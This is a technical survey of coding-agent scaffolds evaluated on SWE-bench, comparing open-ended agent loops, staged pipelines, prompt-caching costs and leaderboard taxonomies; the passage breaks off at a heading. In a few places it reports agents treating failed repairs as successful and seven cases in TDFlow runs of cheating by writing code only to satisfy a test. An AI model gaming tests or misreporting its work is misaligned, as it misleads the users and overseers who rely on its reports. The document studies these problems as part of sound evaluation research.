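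In 2024, SWE-agent solved over a third fewer problems without its special commands. The SWE-agent team says newer models need such commands less because of how they were trained. Developers had optimised the older models for chat, but by 2025 they were optimising models for coding as agents. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes a test that fits this explanation. When the company reduced its own agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to a shell and basic tools for reading, writing and editing, its score on Verified barely changed.

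Verdent concludes instead that the benchmark is too simple to reward good tools. The company has a reason to prefer this explanation, since it sells an agent with more elaborate tools, but the explanation is plausible because most tasks in Verified are short bug fixes. Both explanations may be right. Current models may also remember some of the fixes and so have less need to search.

*Harness Engineering* finds that most of the extra code in OpenHands and the commercial agents serves other purposes, including safety, the user interface and connections to other software, so it isn't necessarily waste. The simplicity of mini-swe-agent also makes it useful for comparing models instead of scaffolds, and SWE-bench's maintainers run every model in it for that purpose.

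### The argument for a minimal scaffold

Anthropic argued for a simple scaffold when it described how it had tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Verified. It wanted to "give as much control as possible to the language model itself". Anthropic provided a prompt, a shell tool and a tool for viewing and editing files, and let the model work until it decided it had finished or ran out of its 200,000-token context. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model was free to ignore it. Anthropic said it wanted the model to use its own judgement about each problem instead of following a hard-coded workflow.

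This minimalism applies more to control than to the tools. Anthropic's engineers worked hard on the tool descriptions, looking for ways the model could misread them. After the model lost track of its current folder, they made the editing tool require full file paths. They found that replacing an exact piece of text was the most reliable way to edit, and they made the tool reject the edit unless that text appeared exactly once in the file. SWE-agent's special commands similarly made some actions easier but let the model decide when to take them.

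The argument for giving the model freedom is strong because a better model can use that freedom without anyone rewriting the scaffold. Anthropic saw the updated model correct itself more often than its predecessors and try different solutions instead of repeating a mistake. A workflow that couldn't return to an earlier step would have wasted that ability. The score of 49%, against a previous best of 45%, is weaker evidence because the new model and the scaffold were introduced together.

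The same account gives two reasons for caution. First, runs can be expensive. One typical success took 12 steps, but many others took hundreds of turns. Second, the model decides when the work is done, and without the hidden tests it often treated failed repairs as successful. An outside check could catch some of these mistakes, but each compulsory check slightly reduces the control that the minimal design gives the model.

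### Coding products in 2026

The main coding products have adopted the loop. *Harness Engineering* found it in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe, and in most of the open-source agents it examined. The comparison dates from July 2026 and used a copy of Claude Code's source from March, so details may have changed. In October, *SWE-Shift* still ran GPT-6 Astra as an agent in the Codex app and Claude Fable 5.1 as one in the Claude Code app. Google has ended Gemini CLI for consumers and replaced it with a closed-source successor.

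| System | What ends a run | Response to repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The model finishes its turn | None; the user can interrupt |
| Codex | The model finishes its turn | None |
| Gemini CLI | The model finishes its turn, or 100 turns pass | Stops after five identical tool calls; after 30 turns, a model also checks for loops |
| OpenCode | The model requests no more tools | Asks the user after three identical calls |
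| Hermes | The model gives a final answer, or 90 turns pass | Warns the model after two identical failures |

In each of these products, the model normally decides when to stop. However, Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, makes the model continue if it has changed code but offers no fresh evidence that it checked the result. The four products from model developers also have plan modes, in which the model prepares a plan before it edits. In Mistral's version, the model can change only the plan file until it leaves that mode.

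The eleven agents in the study rely on text search and the structure of the code to find what they need. None of them searches with embeddings, which Agentless used to find files. A poor first search matters less for an agent than for a fixed pipeline, because the agent can search again with a different word.

### The cost of resending the history

An agent's flexibility has a price, because every call includes everything that came before. Suppose each turn adds *k* tokens to the history. The first call then sends *k* tokens, the second 2*k*, and call number *T* sends *Tk*. The total is

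*k* + 2*k* + … + *Tk* = *kT*(*T* + 1)/2

After 40 turns of 2,000 tokens each, the history contains 80,000 tokens, but the program has sent about 1.64 million (2,000 × 40 × 41/2). Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. In Pigott's experiment, one model's median run was five times as long as another's, so it would send about 25 times as much text if each step added the same number of tokens.

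Prompt caching makes this repetition cheaper. The provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt, and if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, it processes only what is new. Bolin explains that computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, although the amount of text sent still grows with the square of that number. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) puts the saving on input costs at up to 90%.

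The bill can still contain a squared term, because providers may charge a reduced price for cached text instead of nothing. If cached tokens cost a fraction *c* of the normal price, the total is equivalent to

*kT* + *c* × *kT*(*T* − 1)/2

full-price tokens. For the same 40 turns, with *c* at 0.1, that comes to 236,000 instead of 1.64 million. This leaves out the model's own output and any fee for storing text in the cache.

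Caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays identical. Changing the available tools, the model or the working folder can cause a cache miss. An early version of Codex had cache misses because it sometimes listed its external tools in a different order. Codex now handles many changes by adding a message at the end instead of editing an earlier one.

Context compaction deals with a different limit, the amount of text a model can read in one call. When the history passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. In early versions of Codex, the user had to request this and the model wrote a summary. Codex now does it automatically, using an OpenAI service that returns a shorter, partly encrypted history. Rombaut found seven compaction strategies among thirteen agents, so developers have not agreed on the best one.

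Caching and shortening old outputs can work against each other. Without caching, SWE-agent saves a great deal by shortening old outputs, but this changes an earlier part of the prompt on almost every turn, so the provider has to process the last five outputs again. The table applies the three approaches to the same 40-turn example, ignoring the shortened lines themselves, which add little. In the last row, the scaffold summarises the first 40,000 tokens in 4,000 halfway through the run.

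| What the scaffold sends | Without caching | With cached text at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 1,640,000 | 236,000 |
| Only the last five outputs in full | 380,000 | 362,000 |
| The full history, summarised once | 960,000 | 172,000 |

With caching, shortening old outputs costs more than sending everything, at least until a run reaches about 80 turns, so a technique that made sense in 2024 can raise the bill today. Occasional summaries avoid most of this problem because they break the match with the cached text only once. But a summary can leave out something the model needs later, such as a record that it already tried `callable(val)`.

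### What a step limit controls

A turn limit caps the cost of a run only when combined with a maximum output length, because a single command can otherwise print a huge file. With Gemini CLI's default of 100 turns and 2,000 tokens per turn, the formula gives 10.1 million input tokens before caching or compaction, while a run that finishes after 12 turns uses 156,000. An operator can therefore calculate the worst case from the limit but learns little about the likely bill. Two runs with the same limit can also proceed differently, since one may run the tests after every edit while the other never runs them.

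The right limit also depends on the model. SWE-agent's successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 steps, while the unsuccessful ones averaged 21. It submitted 93% of its correct patches before reaching the $4 limit, compared with 69% of all its patches, and Yang and colleagues concluded that a larger budget would probably help little. Anthropic later found that many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes needed hundreds of turns. A limit that would have prevented almost none of GPT-4 Turbo's successful repairs would have cut off many of Claude's.

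## Designs that run agents inside fixed stages

In a staged agent, the program runs a separate agent loop for each stage. The model can search again after a poor result within a stage, but it cannot skip testing if the program always runs a testing stage. Developers differ considerably in which decisions they leave to the model and which they fix in the program.

### AutoCodeRover: search, then patch

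*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into a search stage and a patch stage, each with its own agent. The search agent has seven commands that search the project's syntax tree, which represents code as nested classes, methods and statements, for classes, methods and code fragments. A class search returns only an outline, which keeps the text short. In each round, the model chooses which searches to run, reads the results and decides whether it has enough information to stop. The program allows up to ten rounds.

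The model then outputs the locations to change, which go to the patch agent along with the search history. The agent has three attempts to write a patch that applies to the code and passes a linter.

In a hypothetical AutoCodeRover run on astropy-7166, a bug involving missing docstrings, the model searches for the class `InheritDocstrings`, sees `__init__` in its outline, and requests that method's code, which is enough to find the faulty loop. But if the patch agent then writes the incorrect check `callable(val)`, AutoCodeRover still submits the patch because the basic version runs no tests.

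With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-agent resolved 54, but AutoCodeRover used far fewer tokens, averaging 37,000 per task compared with 245,000 for SWE-agent. AutoCodeRover missed 23 tasks that SWE-agent solved, mainly because the model called commands that weren't in AutoCodeRover's small set, such as `search_file`, and sometimes failed to recover from the error.

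Its successor, described in *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024), adds the missing checks. One agent writes a reproducer before the search, and another reviews each patch after running the reproducer on the old and new code. The reviewer's prompt includes a warning that both the patch and the test may be wrong. In a scikit-learn task, the first patch handled only one of two faulty conversions. The reviewer explained why the error remained, and the patch agent then fixed both conversions.

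SpecRover resolved 93 Lite tasks at $0.65 each, but it mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the new model may account for much of the gain. Its reviewer was only moderately reliable. On the 119 tasks with a reproducer, it accepted 52 patches, 26 of them correct, and did not accept another 16 correct patches.

### PatchPilot: failed tests start a new round

PatchPilot is closer to a fixed pipeline. It has five steps (reproduction, localization, generation, validation and refinement), and Li and colleagues even specified the use of its search tools in the prompt so that the model would not decide this as it went along. The model supplies the content of each step, including a plan of up to three edits for each patch. In the first batch of four patches, one plan aims for a minimal change, one aims for a comprehensive change, and the other two have no special aim.

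The program then ranks the patches by a simple formula, in which a lower number is better:

rank = (1 if the reproducer still shows the bug, otherwise 0) + share of existing tests failed

Lower scores are better, so a patch that fixes the reproduced bug but breaks two of ten existing tests (0.2) ranks above a harmless patch that fixes nothing (1). Agentless has the opposite priority because it filters patches by regression tests first.

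If no patch passes every test, the model receives the best one with its test results and writes four more, up to a total of twelve. If no patch in a batch passes a new test, the program repeats localization and requires at least one file that the model had not chosen before. If that doesn't help, the program restores the original locations. Unlike Agentless, PatchPilot can therefore revise its diagnosis, but the model still doesn't control the order of steps.

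Refinement worked as intended on django-12284, a bug in which a subclass with its own list of choices displayed labels from its parent's list. The best early patch fixed the labels but broke an existing test. Given that test's code and output in the prompt, the model wrote a patch that fixed the labels and passed the test.

Li and colleagues measured the parts by adding them one at a time, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Lite:

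| Version | Tasks resolved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Simple localization and generation, with a majority vote | 98 |
| PatchPilot's localization and generation, with a majority vote | 116 |
| The same, choosing patches with the reproducer | 111 |
| The same, with existing tests as well | 125 |
| The full system, with refinement | 136 |

The drop from 116 to 111 is small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that selecting patches with a reproducer alone favours those that fix the reported bug but break something else, which would explain why the existing tests helped so much.

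On SWE-bench Verified, PatchPilot resolved 268 of 500 tasks at $0.99 each. OpenHands resolved 265 at $2.19 with the same model, and Agentless resolved 254 at $1.19. PatchPilot's advantage over OpenHands is therefore much clearer in cost than in tasks resolved. Li and colleagues also claim that PatchPilot is more stable.

### TDFlow: separate agents and restricted tools

*TDFlow* treats a repair as the task of making a given set of tests pass. Its program runs four steps in a loop:

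1. An agent called Explore Files reads the code and proposes a complete patch. It can view files, search for keywords and list folders, but it cannot edit anything or use a shell.
2. If the patch doesn't apply, an agent called Revise Patch corrects the surrounding lines. Its instructions forbid changes to the new code itself.
3. The program runs all the tests.
4. For each failing test, a separate agent called Debug One steps through the code with a debugger and writes a report on the cause.

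Explore Files then starts again from the original code. It receives the earlier patches, the tests they failed and the reports, but not the long record of how the other agents reached their conclusions. The program allows up to ten rounds. If none succeeds, it submits the patch that passes the most reproducers without breaking a regression test.

Suppose the first patch for the Astropy bug uses `callable(val)`. The new test fails, so Debug One pauses execution at that line, checks the type of `val` and finds that it is a property. It reports that property objects aren't callable, and the next patch accepts both functions and properties. An open-ended agent could do the same, but in TDFlow the program guarantees that the debugging happens.

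When given the developers' own tests, TDFlow resolved 88.8% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4.1 and 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5. These scores are not comparable to ordinary SWE-bench results, because the same tests are used for grading. A system that has them can read exactly what behaviour is required, including details the issue omits, and can check each attempt and stop once one passes.

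Access to the grading tests greatly affects other systems too. With the same tests and GPT-4.1, Agentless reached 61.0% on Lite because it could try up to forty candidate patches and keep any that passed. SWE-agent reached 49.0%. TDFlow's lead over both is large, but it cost $1.51 per task, compared with $0.53 for Agentless.

The percentages also exclude tasks that TDFlow's infrastructure could not run, 22 on Lite and 45 on Verified. Counting these as failures would lower the scores to about 82% on Lite and 86% on Verified.

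When TDFlow had to write its own tests, its score on Verified fell to 68.0% (the paper's introduction gives 69.8%) and its cost per task rose from $1.01 to $4.12. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests and GPT-5 did the rest. Much of the extra money went on trying to pass bad tests, which TDFlow cannot correct once the repair begins.

On tasks where every generated test was valid, TDFlow resolved 93.3%, almost the same as with the developers' tests. The TDFlow paper concludes that the main obstacle is now writing tests rather than repairing code. This is probably too strong, because a model is more likely to write valid tests for issues it understands, and those issues are also easier to fix. The 93.3% therefore partly reflects an easier set of tasks.

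Test writing is a weak point, though. *REAgent* (2026), which describes another repair system, counts a test as correct if it reproduces the bug and passes after the official fix. A simple prompt produced correct tests 13% of the time, and REAgent's more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%. Even these imperfect tests improved its repairs.

### Kozuchi Agent: phases around mini-swe-agent

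Fujitsu's Kozuchi Agent places mini-swe-agent's simple loop within a structure of eight phases: reproducing the issue, writing a test for it, finding the code, finding regression tests, fixing the code, verifying the patch, closing the issue and writing a report (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, *Kozuchi Agent*, 2026). Within each phase, the model chooses its actions and decides whether it has succeeded or should give up. The program's configuration determines what happens after each outcome.

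Scripts, tests and notes are saved in shared files, so they remain available when the program shortens the conversation. When one phase ends, the agent also writes a memo for the next. Besides the shell, the agent has three deterministic tools. One records which lines run and the values of their variables, another shows which functions call the suspect code, and the third edits a line only if it matches the text the model specified.

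Bahrami and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on two GPUs, eight times on each Verified task. A single run resolved 67.7% on average. To pick one patch from the eight, the program runs every run's tests on every patch and computes

score of patch *i* = average over all runs *j* of (0.3 × *Bᵢⱼ* + 0.7 × *Rᵢⱼ*)

where *Bᵢⱼ* is the share of run *j*'s bug tests that patch *i* passes, and *Rᵢⱼ* is the share of its regression tests. The shortest patch wins a tie, which happened on 304 of 495 tasks. With this selection, Kozuchi Agent resolved 374 tasks (74.8%). At least one of the eight patches was correct for 408.

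Kozuchi Agent resolved 41 of 128 Java tasks (32.0%) in another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. It resolved none of the 38 tasks that came from one project, Logstash.

The median Python run made 490 model calls and read 6.2 million tokens, well over a hundred times AutoCodeRover's average, even though its phases were fixed. An operator knew which phases would occur but could predict little about the cost, because a run could take up to 1,000 steps.

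### Which constraints help

Kozuchi Agent's good results don't show whether its phases helped, because Bahrami and colleagues did not test it without the phases, shared files or tools. They varied only the number of runs and the method of choosing a patch. Experiments on the other systems also tend to change several things at once.

**Stage order.** The largest experiment on stage order, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), tested plans given in the prompt, which a model can ignore. It examined 21,120 SWE-agent runs with four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. The standard plan was to find the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Removing this plan lowered the success rate, and repeating it every five steps improved results. Removing one phase also worsened results, even when the model usually skipped that phase.

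A poor plan was worse than none, and adding sensible phases early in the plan sometimes hurt too, particularly when they didn't match how the model normally worked. A good order seems to help, but developers can't assume that more structure is better. The study didn't test whether enforcing the order has any benefit over recommending it.

There is little evidence that restricting an agent's tools improves its repairs. AutoCodeRover failed some tasks because its model lacked a command, and adding Debug One, which has a debugger, raised TDFlow's score on Verified from 87.2% to 94.3%. Restrictions can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as preventing cheating. TDFlow blocks changes to test folders because an agent whose only goal is to pass tests could alter them. Three programmers who inspected its 800 runs found seven cases of cheating, such as special code written only to satisfy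 a test.

Keeping the context short was a main reason for AutoCodeRover's two stages. Ruan (2025), in *Introducing Sonar Foundation Agent*, recalls that when a single agent did the work of both stages in 2024, it lost track of code it had read earlier and often wrote no patch. Ruan gives no figures, but SWE-agent's experiments also suggest that a shorter context helps, since GPT-4 Turbo solved nine fewer SWE-bench Lite tasks when it saw the full history. TDFlow also keeps each agent's context short, but its developers did not test the effect of this separately.

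**Forced validation.** PatchPilot provides the best support for compulsory checks. Existing tests and refinement together took it from 111 tasks to 136. Yet prompting a newer model to write more tests seems to achieve very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied mini-swe-agent on Verified:

| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file | Tasks resolved |
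|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The models often complied, but the number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant.

These results are compatible because the tests come from different sources. PatchPilot gained most from testing when it used tests the project's developers had already written, which a model's misreading of the issue can't affect. An agent that misreads an issue will probably write a test with the same mistake. Kozuchi Agent's results fit this explanation. Choosing among patches using only the tests from each patch's own run would have resolved an estimated 346 tasks, hardly more than the 339 of an average single run, while using the tests from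 all eight runs resolved 376 in Fujitsu's own grading. A compulsory check is therefore most useful when it is independent of the patch. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that validation is unnecessary, because their models could still run the project's existing tests.

### Stages designed for weaker models

The strongest criticism of fixed stages comes from AutoCodeRover's own developers, who now work at Sonar, which sells code-checking software. Ruan, one of the developers, argues that AutoCodeRover's two stages made up for weaknesses that later models don't have, and that an agent's freedom should match its model's ability. The team replaced the stages with a single agent that had a shell, an editor and AutoCodeRover's code search. With the same model, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 58% to 70%.

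Turning on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, made no difference at first. Ruan's team concluded that the prompt was so detailed that the agent did the same things with or without it. A shorter prompt with fewer instructions raised the score to 75%. Sonar (2026) later reported 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5.

The gain of 12 percentage points is substantial, but Sonar changed more than the agent's freedom. The new agent could run any command, and its prompt called for more testing and validation than AutoCodeRover had. The prompt still included instructions to work in stages, including the original two, but Sonar no longer enforced them. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a suitable plan helps even when the model is free to depart from it.

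Ruan's rule also allows for staged designs. Kozuchi Agent runs a much smaller model than the ones Sonar used, and a small model may well need phases and memos that a larger one could do without. Some restrictions are also useful with a strong model. A rule against editing the tests, for example, guards against an agent that pursues its goal too literally, and a more capable model could find more ways to do that.

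## Taxonomies drawn from source code, leaderboards and execution traces

Researchers have classified these designs using leaderboard entries, source code and execution traces. Leaderboard entries include scores but often little documentation. Source code shows what a program allows a model to do. Finding out what the model did requires execution traces, which omit the rules that shaped its actions.

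### Seven groups of leaderboard entries

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined all 79 entries on the Lite leaderboard and all 99 on Verified up to 17 July 2025. The entries came from 80 distinct systems. The leaderboards don't require developers to explain how a system works, so Martinez and Franch reconstructed the designs from sources including papers, blog posts, code repositories and LinkedIn. The most detailed source was a research paper for 40 of the Verified entries and a blog post for 38.

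They classified each system by three properties:

- Who wrote the workflow. Either people set the overall steps, or there is no preset workflow.
- How much freedom the system has over its path. In fixed execution it follows a strict sequence. In scaffolded execution people set the stages and the permitted moves between them, but the model makes decisions within and across stages. Emergent execution matches the open-ended agents described earlier.
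- How many agents it contains: none, one or several.

Some combinations are impossible because a system without an agent cannot create its own workflow. That leaves seven groups, plus an eighth for entries with too little documentation to classify.

| Group | Example | Verified entries | Verified median | Verified best | Lite entries | Lite median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no agent | Agentless | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% | 23 | 27.3% |
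| Fixed, one agent | Nemotron-CORTEXA | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% | 0 | – |
| Fixed, several agents | MASAI | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% | 8 | 36.7% |
| Scaffolded, one agent | PatchPilot | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% | 16 | 38.2% |
| Scaffolded, several agents | AutoCodeRover | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% | 10 | 31.8% |
| Open-ended, one agent | SWE-agent | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% | 10 | 24.8% |
| Open-ended, several agents | CodeStory Aide | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% | 2 | 36.5% |
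| Unclassified | Devlo | 16 | 43.9% | 66.4% | 10 | 36.7% |

The 75.2% in the third row is a result for staged agents, not fixed pipelines, because the systems in that row run agents inside their stages. One of them, AgentScope, scored 63.4%, the group's median. Pipelines like Agentless are in the first row, which has the lowest median and the lowest top score on Verified.

Martinez and Franch compared the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together to determine whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. On Verified, the groups differ significantly (H = 19.41, p = 0.007). Dunn's test, a follow-up that compares pairs of groups, showed that the group without agents differs from three others: fixed with several agents (p = 0.021), scaffolded with one agent (p = 0.013) and open-ended with one agent (p = 0.0003). Martinez and Franch report no significant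 difference between any two groups with agents. The Verified scores therefore separate systems with agents from systems without them, but they don't support preferring either preset stages or free choice.

On Lite, the test narrowly missed finding a significant difference (H = 12.19, p = 0.058). Open-ended single agents had the lowest median there, slightly below the pipelines without agents. Both p-values imply that the test treated the unclassified entries as a separate group. Those entries have nothing in common except poor documentation, so including them makes the overall result harder to interpret.

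### Models and dates behind the scores

Much of the gap between systems with and without agents comes from differences in their age. The no-agent group includes the first baselines from SWE-bench's creators, in which a keyword search picked the files and a model wrote a patch. The best of these baselines resolved 7% of Verified. Judging by the scores that Martinez and Franch list for each model, six of the group's 14 entries are such baselines. Among the later entries, SWE-Fixer resolved 32.8%, Agentless Lite 42.4% and AppMap Navie 47.2%, while Agentless 1.5 reached 50.8%.

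The choice of model matters even more. SWE-agent resolved 22.4% of Verified with GPT-4 in April 2024, and 66.6% by July 2025 after its developers had moved to newer models. Both results belong to the same group, but the 44-point gap between them is larger than the gap between any two group medians in the table. Across all designs, the seven Verified entries that used only GPT-4o have a median of 27%, and the five that used only Claude 4 Sonnet have a median of 70.4%.

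In Martinez and Franch's list, all but three of the systems above 70% relied on a Claude 4 model, although they state that every one did. The three exceptions scored 70.2% to 70.6% and combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with models from OpenAI, Google or both. High scores clearly go with recent models, which most pipelines without agents did not use. Agentless set that group's best score in December 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leaderboard does not show what it would have scored with the models behind the top entries seven months later.

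TRAE, the ByteDance system that reached the top score of 75.2%, used four models from Anthropic and Google. It groups equivalent candidate patches, has an agent test the most common one, and has one or more selector agents vote if the test is inconclusive. A single run of one model through the same stages might have scored much lower.

The statistical tests also treat every entry as an independent observation, although many entries are the same system with a different model. The best group has five entries, so adding one could change its median substantially.

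The number of agents has no obvious effect on the scores, but some developers have reported effects from changing it. Warp, whose system resolved 71% of Verified, tried separate agents for testing, planning and reasoning and found that a single main agent was the most consistent. The company nFactorial replaced a fixed pipeline with several specialised agents, then merged the one that located bugs with the one that fixed them because important information sometimes got lost between the two. These accounts are plausible, but neither company isolated the change in a controlled test.

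nFactorial also illustrates how hard the classification is. Martinez and Franch place its first entry among fixed pipelines with one agent, then later describe the same entry as non-agentic. They checked each other's classifications, but careful checking can't make up for a vague blog post.

### Thirteen scaffolds on twelve dimensions

To avoid vague descriptions, Rombaut read the code of thirteen open-source scaffolds and recorded the version of each so that others can check the claims. The taxonomy has twelve dimensions in three layers. The first layer covers control, such as the structure of the loop. The second covers tools and the environment, including how the system finds code and whether it runs commands in a container. The third covers resources, such as memory and the use of several models. Rombaut left out benchmark scores because differences between models would obscure differences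 between scaffolds.

The main conclusion is that scaffolds vary along spectra rather than falling into distinct types. For example, the number of tools the model can use ranges from zero in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools. Control ranges from Agentless's fixed pipeline to elaborate searches over alternative actions.

Rombaut explains this variety by identifying five loop patterns that developers combine:

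- the ReAct cycle
- writing a patch, testing it and repairing it
- making a plan and carrying it out
- retrying the whole task
- tree search, which explores several alternative actions from the same point

Eleven of the thirteen scaffolds use more than one of these patterns. The exceptions are Agentless, which uses only a pipeline, and mini-swe-agent, which uses only the ReAct cycle. In Moatless Tools, a setting determines whether the same single-step code runs in an ordinary loop or a tree search, so the system's classification depends on its configuration.

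One dimension, the loop driver, comes close to the distinction between pipelines and agents. It records who decides what happens next:

| Driver | Systems |
|---|---|
| The user | Aider |
| The scaffold | Agentless, AutoCodeRover |
| The model | SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline, mini-swe-agent, Moatless Tools, DARS, OpenCode |
| The scaffold between stages, the model within them | Prometheus |

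Rombaut calls this arguably the most fundamental distinction, because it determines whether the user or the model has to find the faulty code. An Aider user adds files to the conversation, so choosing the wrong file is the user's mistake, whereas a model that controls the loop must find the file itself.

Developers usually have the scaffold analyse the project's structure in advance when it sets the order of steps, and usually give the model plain text search when it chooses the steps itself. Comparing Agentless with SWE-agent therefore means comparing two search methods as well as two kinds of control, and a difference in score could come from either.

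Twelve of the thirteen systems fall into three categories when classified by loop driver, which fits awkwardly with the claim that there are only spectra. But systems also vary in how much freedom the model has within a stage, and the spectrum is mostly there. Agentless and AutoCodeRover share a category, although the model in Agentless answers isolated prompts while the model in AutoCodeRover chooses its own searches over several rounds. Prometheus counts as a hybrid because its model picks tools inside stages that the program orders, yet AutoCodeRover's search stage works in much the same way.

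Rombaut did the classification alone, with AI assistants to help navigate the code. A later check of 296 claims confirmed 267 and led to 19 corrections, mostly to line numbers. The taxonomy also leaves out closed products and prompts, and these limits are harder to fix. Leaving out prompts matters here because developers can write a system's stages into its prompt, in which case its code looks like that of any other open-ended agent. Sonar did this when it replaced AutoCodeRover's enforced stages with instructions.

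### Independent samples and refined attempts

Rombaut also distinguishes sampling, in which the model writes several patches independently from the same information, from iteration, in which it revises one patch using the results of earlier attempts. SWE-agent iterated in the invented Astropy run when it used the failure of `callable(val)` to correct its patch.

Agentless samples but does not iterate. Six of the nine model-driven scaffolds only iterate: OpenHands, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. SWE-agent can optionally do both, completing several full runs and then having a reviewer model pick the best patch.

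People can therefore add sampling to an open-ended agent, or iteration to a pipeline, without changing what controls the steps. PatchPilot, for example, follows a fixed order but still refines its patches after failed tests. Since both designs can use either technique, it would be a mistake to credit pipelines with the benefits of voting among candidates, or agents with the benefits of feedback.

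Sampling also complicates leaderboard comparisons. Suppose system A succeeds on 40% of single attempts and system B on 50%, but A makes four attempts per task and B makes one. If the attempts are independent, A produces at least one correct patch for 87% of tasks (1 − 0.6⁴). If it then picks a correct patch 70% of the time when one exists, it resolves 61% of tasks and beats B, even though each of its attempts is less likely to succeed. Real attempts tend to fail together on hard tasks, so the gain from extra attempts would be smaller. Rombaut points out that developers would have to report results for single attempts as well as for several to separate a system's ability to generate correct patches from its ability to select them.

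Tree search adds feedback to sampling. DARS, built from SWE-agent's code, asks the model for several alternatives at certain actions, such as an edit. A second call to the model acts as a critic and picks one. To try another branch, DARS resets its container and repeats every action from the start, so a branch at step 30 requires rerunning 30 commands first.

Moatless Tools can run Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It scores each action from −100 to 100 and passes the scores back to earlier steps, so a failure late in one branch makes the program less likely to return to that branch. It keeps its edits in memory, so it can switch branches with little overhead. In DARS, by contrast, later results don't change the critic's earlier choices.

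### Permissions, hooks and three months of change

*Harness Engineering* examines a newer set of eleven systems. Only six are also in Rombaut's sample, and none is a fixed pipeline like Agentless. The study divides each system into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, orchestration and extensions. Nine of the eleven have an ordinary loop of actions and observations, so the loop no longer distinguishes most products. They differ more in the other six parts.

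Permissions determine which of the model's chosen actions the program will carry out. mini-swe-agent has only limits such as cost and number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In the version Rombaut examined, that second model rated the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and Codex blocked calls rated above 80. A model can therefore control the loop and still need approval for its actions.

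Hooks are commands that a scaffold runs automatically at set moments, such as before a tool call. They let users add a compulsory step to an open-ended agent without changing its code. In a related OpenHands feature, a model judges each finished run and either ends the work or sends the agent back to continue. The same product can therefore be fully open-ended for one team and have fixed checks for another.

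Orchestration means managing several agents. Aider has only one by design, whereas an agent in Claude Code can start others, which can start more. OpenHands can now run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own loop, so a result labeled "OpenHands" may have come from another program's loop. Omnigent, a Databricks program, coordinates eleven other companies' harnesses and has no editing loop of its own.

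*Harness Engineering* compares the July versions of eight of its systems with the April 2026 versions, which its authors had already studied. In those three months, Codex had copied the names of Claude Code's hooks exactly and added a tool for importing Claude Code's sessions and settings. OpenHands could now read Claude Code's plugin format. Developers had also moved rules about behaviour from prompts into configuration files. Three of the general observations from April already needed substantial revision. The comparison reveals little about changes in Claude Code, because the Claude Code source it used dates from March.

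*Harness Engineering* is useful for classification because it shows that a label from 2024 may no longer describe a product with the same name. It doesn't measure which design repairs bugs best.

### A flow graph from recorded runs

Ceka and colleagues started from how systems behave when they run. They collected runs of five systems (Agentless, AutoCodeRover, MASAI, SWE-agent and OpenHands) on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or both. They then merged the systems' actions into one graph. Each node is a kind of action, such as editing a snippet of code, and each edge is a move from one kind to the next.

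To build the graph, the team first had Claude Sonnet 4 summarise every step of a run. It summarised the fourth step of AutoCodeRover's run on the Astropy bug as "Formulate initial search strategy and request API calls". Human annotators corrected the summaries and grouped similar actions from different systems under shared names, so a step that retrieves code might be labelled "Provide Context". A third reviewer settled disagreements, and the team checked the result against each system's code and documentation.

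The number on each edge is how many systems make that move, from one to five, so a move that SWE-agent makes hundreds of times looks the same as one it makes once.

Ceka and colleagues identified the most important activities by counting the edges that lead into each node. Special commands had eight, providing context and selecting important classes or functions had six each, filtering patches had five, and editing a snippet had four. From these counts they concluded that all five systems share the core activities of finding the code, writing the patch and reproducing the bug. That conclusion is sensible, but the counts support it only weakly, because they depend on how finely the annotators divided the actions, and because an activity can be essential even if only one edge leads into it.

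The graph is more useful for seeing how the systems differ. MASAI and Agentless produce several candidate patches and rank them, while SWE-agent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover refine a single patch. MASAI also refines its candidates, which Agentless doesn't. This matches Rombaut's contrast between sampling and iteration, though the evidence is different in kind.

The systems also write tests at different times. MASAI writes them early, while SWE-agent and OpenHands, according to Ceka and colleagues, write them after the patch. SWE-agent's developers, however, found that successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo always began by creating a reproduction file or searching. The later runs used other models, which may explain the difference, or Ceka and colleagues may have counted reproduction scripts separately from tests. In the graph, Agentless's code sets the order of the nodes for any model, while SWE-agent's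 order depends on the models in the sample, so a newer model could behave differently in the same scaffold.

### Where the schemes disagree

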